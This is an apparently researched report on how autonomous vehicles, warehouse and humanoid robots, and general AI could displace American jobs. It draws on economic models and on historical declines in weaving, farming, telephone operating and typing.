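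Autonomous truck fleets are still tiny. Aurora, the leading company on American highways, had 25 trucks operating in July 2026 and forecast "a couple of hundred" by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026). Aurora took in $2 million in the second quarter and lost $270 million. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that its autonomous trucks had covered 440,000 miles by June. One long-haul driver, covering roughly 100,000 miles a year, would take between four and five years to drive that far.

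FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) gives a target of raising production to 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026. Federal rules generally limit a truck driver to 11 hours of driving a day, so a driverless truck that ran for 22 hours a day would do the driving of two people. A year's output of 1,000 trucks would then replace the work of 2,000 drivers, or less than 0.1 percent of the occupation. Companies would have to add about 4,500 trucks a year to offset the job growth that the government projects, and about 52,000 a year to reach the Senate staff's figure.

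If truck output doubled every year from 1,000 in 2027, it would pass 52,000 in 2033. The trucks built by then would do the work of about 250,000 drivers, close to Viscelli's number. So a loss of a few hundred thousand trucking jobs by the mid-2030s is possible, but an industry that has barely started would have to double its output every year for several years.

Self-driving trucks have lagged behind self-driving taxis partly because trucks cross state lines, so a trucking company needs permission along the whole route, while a taxi company can start in one city with friendly rules. California began allowing tests of the trucks only in April 2026 (Fong, 2026, *Has the Autonomous Trucking Revolution Arrived?*). Aurora and its competitor Kodiak received the first permits in August, days after the Teamsters sued to have the rules repealed (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks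 are already testing*).

Trucks also need much more distance to stop, and a broken-down truck can block several lanes. The law used to require a driver to place warning triangles behind it, which a driverless truck could not do. The US transport department has since allowed flashing beacons on the cab instead. *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026) reports that in October the department set out a path from limited deployments to wider use. Congress is considering a bill that would override state laws.

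The companies' own timetables deserve some caution. Kodiak says that its safety case for long-haul driving is 93 percent complete and that it will launch by the end of 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). But Paxton lists Starsky, Locomation and other companies that shut down, and notes that Waymo and Uber abandoned trucking. The truck maker Paccar, an Aurora partner, still doesn't plan to remove drivers from its autonomous trucks.

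Driverless taxis are growing much faster. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, cites a reported target of 8,000 by the end of 2026. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, counts 13 metropolitan areas.

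*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September. If a human driver completes two rides an hour for 160 hours a month, Waymo did the work of about 4,800 full-time drivers in the state that month. A national fleet of 20,000 cars, each on the road for 16 hours a day, would cover the hours of at most 56,000 full-time drivers. The number of jobs lost would be lower, because some passengers would not otherwise have taken a taxi and nearly half of Waymo's miles carry nobody. Much of the loss would not appear in layoff figures, because most ride-hailing drivers are contractors, who would get fewer fares rather than be laid off.

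Driverless trucks may also fill vacancies before they displace anyone. Fong describes a driver shortage caused by stricter English requirements and a crackdown on licences for foreign nationals. But the shortage has raised drivers' pay, which gives hauliers more reason to automate.

### The 600,000 people Amazon may not hire

Warehouses suit machines better than roads do because one owner controls the building and can redesign it around the machines. In October 2025 the New York Times reported on internal documents from Amazon, which employed almost 1.2 million people in the United States. Its robotics team aimed to eventually automate 75 percent of operations. Amazon expected to avoid hiring more than 160,000 people it would otherwise need by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item. It hoped to sell twice as many products by 2033 without adding to its US workforce, which would avoid more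 than 600,000 hires.

Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. It also said it was about to hire 250,000 people for the holidays, though seasonal hiring is weak evidence about a plan for 2033.

Avoided hiring is different from layoffs. If the plan worked exactly, Amazon would displace no workers and still employ 1.2 million people in 2033, when it would have needed about 1.8 million without the robots. Those who lost out would be the people who might have taken the other 600,000 jobs, and they couldn't be identified. Competitors might lay people off if they lost sales to Amazon's lower prices, but the 600,000 figure doesn't include those layoffs.

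The plan could still lead to job cuts if sales grow less than expected. Suppose the robots double output per worker but sales grow by only 50 percent. Amazon would need 900,000 people, and 300,000 existing jobs would disappear. It could probably manage this with few layoffs, because warehouse workers leave so often. In 2021 the New York Times put turnover among Amazon's hourly staff at about 150 percent a year. At that rate, a warehouse with 1,000 jobs would hire around 1,500 people a year to stay the same size.

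### How many jobs an industrial robot replaces

Factories have used robots for long enough that economists can measure the effect on jobs. In a 2020 study, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007. Some places had more of the industries that were installing robots, especially car making. A local slump could have affected both robot purchases and employment, so they used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe to isolate the robots' effect.

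One additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent, in Schaal's summary of the study. With about 60 percent of adults employed, a thousand workers correspond to roughly 1,670 adults:

**0.2% × 1,670 ≈ 3.3 jobs lost per robot**

The country added about 120,000 robots in that period, which implies a loss of roughly 400,000 jobs. That figure includes jobs lost in local shops, because laid-off factory workers spend less there.

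Studies from other countries mostly find smaller effects. In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs, but that new service jobs made up for the loss. Many existing workers moved to different roles at the same employer, and fewer young people entered manufacturing. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels studied 17 countries and found no significant effect on total employment, although the share of work done by low-skilled people fell.

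Studies of individual firms can look even more encouraging, but they are easy to misread. French companies that bought robots grew and hired, partly by taking business from competitors that did not. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Claire Lelarge found that, counting the competitors' losses, employment in the industry fell. The American and German results may both be right for their own countries, since German manufacturers export heavily and German workers have stronger job protection. The figure of 3.3 jobs per robot is therefore better treated as a high estimate than as a constant. Schaal also warns against applying it to AI software, because one firm's use of software leaves no less for others.

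### Humanoid robots

The robots in those studies are mostly fixed arms that repeat a few movements, often behind a safety fence. A general-purpose robot would switch between tasks, and a humanoid has a roughly human shape so it can work in places designed for people. The research firm Omdia estimated that makers shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, many to laboratories, schools and entertainment venues. The International Federation of Robotics counted 542,000 new industrial robots in 2024, about 34,000 of them in the United States.

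Humanoid robots have become fairly cheap to buy, but that does not mean they do much work. In 2025 the Chinese company Unitree advertised its small G1 from $16,000, and the company 1X offered a home robot for $20,000. The robot maker Figure said in November 2025 that its machines had loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours at a BMW plant in South Carolina. That is about 72 parts an hour on a single task, and a full-time employee would work the same number of hours in seven or eight months.

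Another maker, UBTech, told the Financial Times in early 2026 that its humanoids were 30 to 50 percent as productive as people, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes. Elon Musk had predicted that Tesla would have several thousand Optimus robots doing useful work by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he conceded that Tesla's factories were not yet using them in any material way, but he also announced plans for a production line that could eventually make a million a year.

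Speed matters because it determines how many robots an employer has to buy. Replacing one million workers in five years means replacing 200,000 a year:

**robots needed per year = 200,000 ÷ workers replaced by each robot**

| Assumption | Workers replaced by each robot | Robots needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| One shift a day at half human speed | 0.5 | 400,000 |
| Two shifts at half speed | 1 | 200,000 |
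| Two shifts at full speed | 2 | 100,000 |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo's ratio for industrial robots | 3.3 | about 61,000 |

The first three rows leave out breakdowns. If robots were out of service a fifth of the time, employers would need 25 percent more of them. Even the figure in the last row is nearly twice the number of industrial robots the United States installed in 2024, and some of those only replaced old ones. One million workers is just 0.6 percent of American employment.

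If humanoid shipments doubled every year from 13,000 in 2025, they would reach about 208,000 in 2029, enough for the second row if every robot went to an American employer and worked two shifts. Goldman Sachs forecast in 2024 that makers would ship about 250,000 worldwide in 2030 and 1.4 million in 2035. On these numbers, humanoids are unlikely to eliminate many millions of American jobs by 2030. The years after that are much less certain, because better software could make robots already in factories faster and more versatile.

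### More work for electricians

Some forecasters expect AI to raise demand for physical work, at least for a while. Data centres need electricians, pipefitters and builders, and this demand has already begun to create work: Goldman Sachs counts 216,000 extra construction jobs since 2022. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimated that the construction industry needed to attract 349,000 new workers in 2026 and 456,000 in 2027. The group has a stake in these estimates because it represents employers who want a larger supply of workers.

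In Anthropic's extreme scenario, pay outside office work rises a lot, which points to the same conclusion. But that rise depends on robots improving slowly and on people still having the money to hire a plumber.

Construction jobs also end when the building is finished. A data centre that takes more than a thousand people to build may need only a hundred or so to run. Companies therefore have to keep starting new ones to keep the same builders employed. The whole US construction industry employs about 8 million people, roughly half the number of workers Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace over a decade, so it could absorb only a small share of them. Workers would also need training, and an electrician's apprenticeship usually lasts four or five years. A bookkeeper who lost her job in 2029 and started one straight away would qualify in 2033 or 2034.

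## If machines could do all work

If machines could do every job, including physical work, displaced workers would have no safer occupation to move into, and job loss could be total and permanent. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2047 or by 2116, depending on how the question was worded. Economists have used mathematical models to work out what would follow, and which assumptions lead to lasting job loss. These models can't be used to tell whether machines will ever get that far.

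### A race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, study the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task people can. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by how much computing power a machine needs for each. Adding up a spreadsheet ranks low, while walking over rough ground ranks high even though people find it easy. As computing improves, the frontier between the tasks machines can do and those only people can do moves up the ranking.

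At first automation raises wages, because people can concentrate on the tasks that machines can't do. But this works only if the economy has enough capital, meaning machines, buildings and computers. Workers stay scarce, and well paid, as long as

**capital per worker > share of tasks machines can do ÷ share only people can do**

Korinek and Suh measure capital so that one unit does as much of a task as one worker. They start with 4.6 units per worker and with machines able to do 61 percent of tasks, which makes the right-hand side of the condition about 1.6. If nobody built more capital, the condition would fail once machines could do 82 percent of tasks. There would then be more workers than the remaining human tasks needed, so some would have to compete with machines. That competition would pull everyone's wage down to what a machine earns, even though nearly a fifth of tasks would still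 need a person.

New capital raises that limit, so the outcome depends on whether investment keeps up with automation. Korinek and Suh simulated four cases and took the 20-year and 5-year timelines from a guess Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023.

| Case | Tasks left to people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Slow automation without end | Shrink by 1% a year, never reaching zero | Keep rising, roughly in line with output |
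| Full automation in 20 years | None after year 20 | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Full automation in 5 years | None after year 5 | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation, then slow progress | Shrink quickly at first, never reaching zero | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Wages may not keep rising even if some tasks always require humans. Under Korinek and Suh's assumed values, wages grow in the long run only if machines take over less than 18 percent of the remaining human tasks each year, and they grow fastest when machines take over 9 percent a year.

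In the two cases with full automation, the same values imply that wages end up at about 36 percent of their starting level, even though output eventually grows by 18 percent a year. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) points out that other versions of the model fit today's economic data equally well but give a different final wage, so the 36 percent isn't an estimate of what would happen.

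The basic model also leaves out faster scientific progress, which could make wages rise again after a collapse. Nor does it include scarce natural resources, which could lower wages permanently. When Korinek and Suh added a fixed resource that earns 10 percent of income, wages peaked after about 10 years even with slow automation. Trammell and Korinek doubt that such limits will stop growth soon. Natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and people use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that sunlight delivers.

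### Work that growth depends on, and other work

*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by Pascual Restrepo, reaches a less alarming result about wages. Restrepo, the Yale economist who studied industrial robots with Acemoglu, also advises Anthropic on economics. He assumes that AI can do any work with enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit.

Restrepo separates *bottleneck* work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which doesn't have to. Producing energy, delivering goods, doing science and defending the country are probably bottlenecks. Hospitality, literature, design, customer support and the work of judges may be supplementary.

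Machines would eventually do at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If people made all the deliveries, a growing economy would run short of them, and their price would rise until it was worth using computing power to make deliveries too. People might still work alongside the machines, and some supplementary work might stay entirely human.

Restrepo wrote that much of today's work "may never be automated". Fortune (2026) put this more strongly, reporting that, according to Restrepo, most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Keeping such a job would not mean good pay, because in the model employers leave this work to people when enough of them will do it for less than the computing power would cost.

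### Full employment with almost none of the income

Once machines can do a job, an employer won't pay a person more than the machine would cost:

**highest possible wage = computing power needed to replace the worker × price of that computing power**

This wage stays above zero because the computing power needed to replace the worker could produce something valuable elsewhere. But the wage doesn't rise as the economy accumulates more computing power. Suppose, for illustration, that 160 million Americans each earn $60,000, exactly what it would cost to replace them, while income from computing power grows.

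| Income from computing power | Total wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| $9.6 trillion | $9.6 trillion | 50% |
| $96 trillion | $9.6 trillion | 9% |
| $960 trillion | $9.6 trillion | 1% |

In this example, workers go from earning half of all income to almost none, even though nobody loses a job or takes a pay cut. If AI also speeds up science, wages in Restrepo's model rise with technology, but output rises faster, so labour's share still falls towards zero.

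The fall could take a while even after AGI arrives. Trammell and Korinek estimate that Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million programs as capable as a human brain, if software as efficient as the brain existed. That capacity has doubled about every ten months. If it kept growing at that pace, it would match the brains of all 8 billion people in about eight years, and labour would then earn at most half of all income. If replacing a brain takes a thousand times as much computing power, as the top of Restrepo's range implies, reaching that point would take about sixteen years. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, doubt that computing power can keep growing so fast, because improvements in chips have slowed.

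### Whether workers end up poorer

Restrepo concludes that total wages after AGI would be at least as high as before it. If they were lower, a group of workers could set up a zone without AGI, produce what they used to produce, and earn their old wages. The argument fails if the zone also needs land or energy, because its members would have to outbid the machines' owners for those resources.

Whether workers end up worse off also depends on the starting point. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power at all, whereas today's workers already earn more because machines help them. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation equals the wage in an economy with no automated tasks, which is 36 percent of the starting wage. The two models are compatible because workers could be no worse off than people without machines and still be much poorer than they are now. This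 is one reason Thompson and colleagues consider the benefit to workers "much less assured".

Even if total wages held up, some people would earn less. Restrepo expects a fairly smooth transition if a shortage of computing power delays automation, because workers would have time to move between tasks. If software causes the delay instead, a sudden advance could automate the last task a group of workers can do, and their pay would drop at once.

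### Arguments that people will always have work

Economists often accuse people who predict permanent job loss of the lump-of-labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that the amount of work is fixed. New occupations account for most job growth since 1940, but new work preserves jobs only if people do it. Trammell and Korinek argue that people have a limited set of abilities, so machines that matched all of them could do any new task a person could. If companies could also build as many of these machines as they wanted, the amount of work could grow without limit and still not create a need for people.

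Comparative advantage is a better argument that people would still have work. Even if AI outperforms people at everything, it may pay to use AI where its lead is greatest and leave the rest to people. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economist Noah Smith, gives the example of a medical appointment worth $1,000 with an AI doctor and $200 with a human one. If the same computing power could do $2,000 worth of engineering, it makes sense to use the computing power for engineering and let the human doctor see the patient.

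This argument depends on computing power staying scarce. As companies use more of it for engineering, each extra unit is likely to be worth less. Once an extra unit is worth less than $800 in engineering, AI should take the appointment too, because it adds $800 more there than the human doctor does. Smith answers that a richer society will always find more valuable uses for AI. In Restrepo's model, by contrast, the price of computing power settles at a fixed level as companies spread it across every use.

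Computing power is scarce for now. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once using the strongest models, while the United States alone has more than 160 million workers. With efficient open models, the same chips could run billions of agents. Smith also accepts that AI could take too much of the energy and land that people need, and favours legal limits on data centres to prevent this.

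*On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, but not whether the wage is enough to live on.

Demand for human service could survive even if machines were cheaper at everything, because some customers want a person. In *Transformative AI*, a talk at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) lists human connection, sport, the arts, religion and the oversight of AI as lasting roles for people. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whom people watch because of their struggle. Restrepo is more doubtful about care, and asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked a human touch.

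This argument assumes there would be enough of this work for everyone, which is doubtful. If one-to-one services had to replace all 162.8 million American jobs at 40 hours a week, every adult would need to buy about 24 hours of other people's time each week. Performers and priests serve many people at once, so demand for them would replace even fewer jobs. Customers would also need a source of income to pay for these services.

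Governments could reserve work for people by law. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as judge, priest and lawmaker "nostalgic" if society keeps them for humans after machines can do them. In their 20-year scenario, a government that starts limiting automation around year 14 can keep wages growing. The country still gets richer, but it eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had. Voters would therefore have to keep accepting a growing loss of output. In his talk, Korinek lists legal barriers as temporary. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, keeping the human judges would be hard to justify.

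### The comparison with horses

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they still lost that work. Since 1890 their number has fallen by about 40 percent worldwide and 90 percent in Europe, according to *On comparative advantage and AGI*. Smith argues that this happened because horses needed city land and human care, which became more valuable for other purposes once motor vehicles arrived. People could lose out in a similar way if the owners of AI bid up the price of energy and land.

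Trammell and Korinek add that total spending on horses has never come close to zero, because tastes matter as well as technology. Horses kept for riding and racing are a reasonable comparison for human athletes and musicians in a fully automated economy.

The history of horses is a fair warning about wages, but it is a poor guide to how people would live. Horses' owners decided how many to keep, and horses had no savings and no vote. People who can't earn a living may still own shares in the machines or elect a government that taxes those machines.

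### No jobs, very low pay or no need to work

In both Korinek and Suh's model and Restrepo's, wages adjust until everyone who is able to work has a job, so full automation affects pay but not the number of jobs. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, observes that there will always be a job for someone willing to work for almost nothing, but the wage may not buy enough food. Barnett's personal guess is that there is a one in three chance of wages falling that low within 20 years, because machines could multiply faster than the factories, land and energy that make labour productive.

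If wages can't fall, for example because of minimum-wage laws, the same pressure leaves people without jobs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labour market with fixed wages, in which 300 people apply alongside AI systems for jobs at 25 firms. AI costs 70 percent of a human wage, and each AI applicant can apply to five firms at a time.

On average, firms dismissed about 22 people in each run, and 94 percent of them found work again at some point. Yet unemployment was 4.1 percentage points higher than without AI, and about 12 fewer people had jobs. Dismissed workers who found a new job took an opening that another person could have had, and many of the other openings went to AI. Total employment can therefore fall lastingly even when most dismissed workers find new jobs.

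When AI cost as much as a person, firms dismissed nobody, but unemployment rose by 9.2 points. Firms had less reason to expand than when AI was cheap, and AI still filled many of the vacancies. The effect on unemployment also depended on how much more customers bought when prices fell, ranging from 7.2 points when they bought only a little more to almost nothing when they bought a lot more.

The simulation is tiny, and Fofanah chose its settings to show how the process works, not to match a real economy. Even without AI, the firms offer only about 250 positions for 300 people, so the percentages can't be used to predict what would happen in the United States.

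People might also stop working because they no longer need a wage. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make most people much better off even as wages collapse, because people could live on investments and other income. All three work at Mechanize, which is trying to automate work, so they have an interest in that conclusion. The conclusion depends on who gets the income from machines. People without investments would need a share of it from the government, and Restrepo suggests a universal income or public ownership of computing power.

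You would need data on people's incomes, not just employment, to distinguish this outcome from a disaster. A person who lives comfortably on dividends lowers the participation rate as much as one who has given up looking for work.

A good income might not replace everything that work provides. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the economist John Maynard Keynes, who worried in 1930 that an end to scarcity would leave mankind "deprived of its traditional purpose". Restrepo's title refers to a similar loss. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in a fully automated economy their absence would make almost no difference.

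## How fast earlier technologies removed jobs

No machine has come close to doing all human work, but machines have several times taken over nearly all of one kind. Weaving at a handloom, farming, connecting telephone calls and typing were all once common occupations, and most of those jobs have gone. The speed of those declines gives a standard for judging forecasts about AI. To compare declines of different lengths, convert each to a yearly rate:

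**rate = 1 − (1 − share lost)^(1/years)**

Losing half of all jobs in ten years, for example, works out at 6.7 percent a year.

An occupation can shrink substantially without dismissals. If careers last 40 years, workers' ages are evenly spread and employers hire nobody, retirement alone cuts the occupation by a quarter in ten years and by half in twenty. When jobs disappear faster than this, some workers must also be leaving in mid-career.

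### Handloom weavers

In the late 18th century, British factories began spinning cotton by machine. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton by hand had taken more than 50,000 hours of work, and by about 1795 it took 300 hours with machines. Plentiful, cheap yarn created so much work for weavers, who still worked by hand at home, that many former spinners took up weaving. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) gives estimates of 108,000 handloom weavers in 1788 and 240,000 in 1820.

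The power loom, invented in the 1780s, was at first hardly faster than a handloom. Britain had about 2,400 of them in 1813 and 100,000 by 1833. The number of handloom weavers held at 240,000 until 1831, then fell to 40,000 by 1850 and 3,000 by 1862. Handloom weaving lost 237,000 jobs in those 31 years, an average decline of 13 percent a year.

The weavers' pay collapsed long before their jobs disappeared. Average weekly earnings fell from 240 pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830, when the number of weaving jobs had not yet fallen.

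Handloom weavers stayed in the trade partly because they had few alternatives. Weaving factories employed only 11,000 people in 1820 and preferred women and children, whom they could pay less. Some weavers also refused to give up their independence for factory discipline.

The historian E. P. Thompson claimed that the occupation died out with its members, because nobody new joined and poverty killed many weavers early. Open University's *‘Alas Poor Weavers’* reports that other historians dispute both the timing and the cause, and that few researchers have looked for records of early deaths. Retirement seems to explain only part of the decline. With no new entrants after 1831, about 40 percent of weavers would have retired by 1847, but 78 percent had gone. The rest of the decline must have come from weavers who changed jobs or died young.

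The total number of factory workers and handloom weavers in the cotton industry fell from 427,000 in 1831 to 330,000 in 1847, then rose to 455,000 in 1862. The industry therefore took about 30 years to replace the jobs it had lost, and many of the new jobs went to different people.

### When British wages lagged output

Workers outside weaving also waited a long time to benefit. Charles Feinstein estimated that British real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12 percent between 1780 and 1840. According to Robert Allen, output per worker rose by about 46 percent over the same period. He called the lag in wages "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in the 1840s.

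Gregory Clark found that real wages rose by 51 percent between 1815 and 1851, against 21 percent in Feinstein's figures and 25 percent in Allen's. The three largely agree about what employers paid but disagree about prices. Clark originally assumed that bread and flour took 18.5 percent of a working family's budget, while Feinstein put the share at about 30 percent. Clark's estimate relied partly on a political pamphlet from 1734, and he later raised it. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's price index, but even on Clark's figures, real wages hardly grew before the 1810s.

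On Allen's figures, a weaver who was 20 in 1806 would have been nearly 50 when wages in general began to rise steadily. Along with machines, war, bad harvests and rapid population growth held down living standards. Britain had no mass unemployment in this period, so a transition can go badly for workers even when most of them have jobs.

The economist David Ricardo, who lived through the change, told Parliament in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he had revised his views, and wrote that if machines could do all the work people did, "there would be no demand for labor".

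### Farm work

In 1880, 41 percent of American workers were farmers or farm labourers (Deming, Ong and Summers, *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, 2024). The share then fell by about 4 percentage points a decade until 1960. The number of farm workers kept rising for a time because the population was growing, but it fell from about 13.6 million in 1910 to 4.5 million in 1970, a loss of about 9 million jobs, or an average of 1.8 percent a year.

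A decline this slow can happen mostly because farmers' children choose other work. Farm employment fell fastest from 1950 to 1970, by 54 percent. Retirement alone could have reduced it by 50 percent if no young people had started farming. Some did, so many workers must have left in mid-career. They included Southern sharecroppers, whose work the mechanical cotton picker took over.

Higher pay elsewhere also drew people off the land. *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019) cites research finding that American farmers were slow to replace horses with tractors mainly because labour was cheap. Tractors took over once real farm wages had doubled between 1940 and 1950. Many farm workers therefore left at a time when other employers wanted them.

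### Telephone operators

Operators connected early telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Automatic switching, which let callers dial for themselves, dates from 1889. AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and converted its last exchange to dial in 1978.

For decades, the number of telephone calls grew faster than machines could take them over. The number of women working as operators rose from 88,000 in 1910 to 235,000 in 1930, according to Daugherty. Price puts the total number of operators at about 342,000 at mid-century, 40,000 in 1984 and 1,460 in 2019. Between 1950 and 1984, the total fell by about 6 percent a year. These figures exclude private switchboards in offices and hotels, which employed about another million operators in 1950, according to Conversable Economist (2020).

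In any one city, the change was sudden. Feigenbaum and Gross (2020), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used company records and thousands of newspaper articles to date each city's switch to dialling, then compared census records from before and after. After a city switched, the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent and never recovered.

Young women's overall employment did not fall. The share of young working women who were operators dropped by about 1.5 percentage points, while the share in secretarial work rose by 0.5 points and in restaurant work by 0.8. Newspapers in those cities also carried about 20 percent more job advertisements for typists and waitresses. Young women's employment did fall after the switch in some cities, including those that the Great Depression hit hardest.

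Women who were already operators did worse. Many had changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used online family trees to trace about 27,000 of them from one census to the next. Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those in other cities. Those over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Roughly a tenth of those still working had moved to a lower-paying occupation because of the switch.

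Much of the decline probably came from hiring fewer young women. Up to 40 percent of operators left every year. At that rate, an exchange with 100 operators that stopped hiring would have 60 after one year and 22 after three. AT&T usually spent two or three years preparing each exchange for dialling, but it needed staff at the switchboard until the night of the changeover. Censuses taken ten years apart can't show how many operators AT&T dismissed.

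### Typists

Some young women who would once have become telephone operators became typists instead, and computers later eliminated most of those jobs too. The United States had roughly 300,000 typists and word processing operators in 2000 and about 40,000 in 2023, a loss of about 8 percent a year. Managers and professionals took over most of the work by doing their own typing.

Some typists took on other office work and became administrative assistants, so part of the decline in typist jobs is a change of job title. Goldman Sachs examined 25 disrupted occupations, including typists, and found that a rise in departures usually contributed more to the decline in employment than a fall in hiring. That suggests employers did more than leave vacancies unfilled, but departures include people who retired or quit, so the share who were dismissed is unknown.

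### Why better machines took decades to spread

Electric power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the power driving machinery in American factories. Their share did not pass half until around 1920. In 1990, the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned shafts running the length of the building. Belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts. This saved little.

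The bigger gain came from giving each machine its own small motor. Workers could then stop one machine without stopping the others, and managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and house them in a lighter, single-storey building. But this often meant building a new factory, and owners were reluctant to abandon an old one that still made money.

AT&T faced a similar problem in replacing its telephone operators. Although it was rich, knew the technology well and made its own equipment, automation took nearly a century. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) attributes the delay to how much of the business depended on operators. Replacing them meant changing telephones, numbers, directories, billing and prices.

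The savings also depended on the size of the town. Ten subscribers can make 45 connections, but 10,000 can make about 50 million. Automatic switching was therefore most useful in big cities and barely worth the cost in small towns until the equipment improved. Rising wages during and after the First World War have a larger role in Price's account, but Feigenbaum and Gross conclude from company records that the complexity of manual switching mattered more than the labour market.

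Some technologies spread much faster because users have little else to change. Farmers could plant hybrid corn in the same fields with the same equipment, and adopted it quickly where it suited local conditions. An AI tool that fits into a company's existing system could spread quickly too.

A slow start can also mislead forecasters. In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker suggested that the decline in telephone operator jobs might be nearly over, because no machine in the foreseeable future could handle the full variety of calls. AT&T installed its first permanent electronic switching system the next year, and most of the remaining jobs were gone within two decades.

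### New occupations since 1940

About 60 percent of American workers in 2018 worked in occupations that did not exist in 1940, according to an estimate by the economist David Autor and co-authors, cited by Tawil. Autor's team compared successive editions of the Census Bureau's list of job titles to find new kinds of work, such as mental-health counselling and wind-turbine maintenance.

The estimate is strong evidence that economies create new work, but it does not show that new jobs replaced old ones one for one. About 47 million Americans had jobs in 1940 and 156 million in 2018. If 40 percent of workers in 2018 were in older occupations, that is about 62 million people, more than the total employed in 1940. So new occupations mainly absorbed a growing workforce. In the most disruptive AI forecasts, new occupations would have to make up for a large fall in employment in existing ones.

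New occupations have also grown slowly. Goldman Sachs's economists, whom Edwards quotes, count more than 6 million people in computer occupations that did not exist 30 to 40 years ago, and another 8 to 9 million in work that depends on online platforms, e-commerce, video games and the like. The total is close to the 15 million workers the bank expects AI to displace in ten years. These jobs, which are only some of the new ones, took three or four times as long to appear.

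Deming and colleagues measured how quickly the mix of jobs changed by tracking each occupation's share of employment over more than a century. Harvard Gazette's *Is AI already shaking up labor market?* (2025) calls this change "occupational churn". If clerks fell from 10 to 7 percent of workers and carers rose from 5 to 8 percent, those two changes would add 6 points to total churn.

By this measure, the years from 1990 to 2017 were the most stable since 1880, despite the spread of computers and the internet. But Marginal Revolution's *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024) describes the last four years of the data as more disruptive than any period since the 1970s, though the pandemic makes it hard to tell how much was due to AI. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025) report in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* that retail sales jobs fell by 25 percent in a decade,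 and they think online shopping is the likely cause.

Jobs have changed slowly for a long time, so few of today's workers or managers have lived through a change as large as the move out of farming. This also makes the recent past a poor guide to how much change an economy can absorb.

### Past declines and AI forecasts compared

The last column of the table shows the average number of jobs lost each year as a share of all jobs in the country at the start of the period.

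| Jobs and period | Share lost | Yearly rate | Yearly loss as a share of all jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Past declines** | | | |
| US farm workers, 1910–1970 | 67% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| US telephone company operators, 1950–1984 | 88% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| US typists, 2000–2023 | 87% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| British handloom weavers, 1831–1850 | 83% | 9% | about 0.15% |
| **Forecasts and scenarios** | | | |
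| Goldman Sachs: all workers, over ten years | 9% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Anthropic, substantial: cognitive jobs, mid-2026 to start of 2030 | 3.9% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Boston Consulting Group: all jobs, over five years | 10–15% | 2.1–3.2% | 2–3% |
| Anthropic, extreme: cognitive jobs, mid-2026 to start of 2030 | 21.5% | 6.7% | 3.8% |
| Senate staff: all jobs, over ten years | 61% | 9.0% | 6.1% |
| Amodei: entry-level white-collar jobs, over five years | 50% | 12.9% | 1.2–2.5% |

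The last figure for Amodei assumes that entry-level jobs make up 20 to 40 percent of white-collar work.

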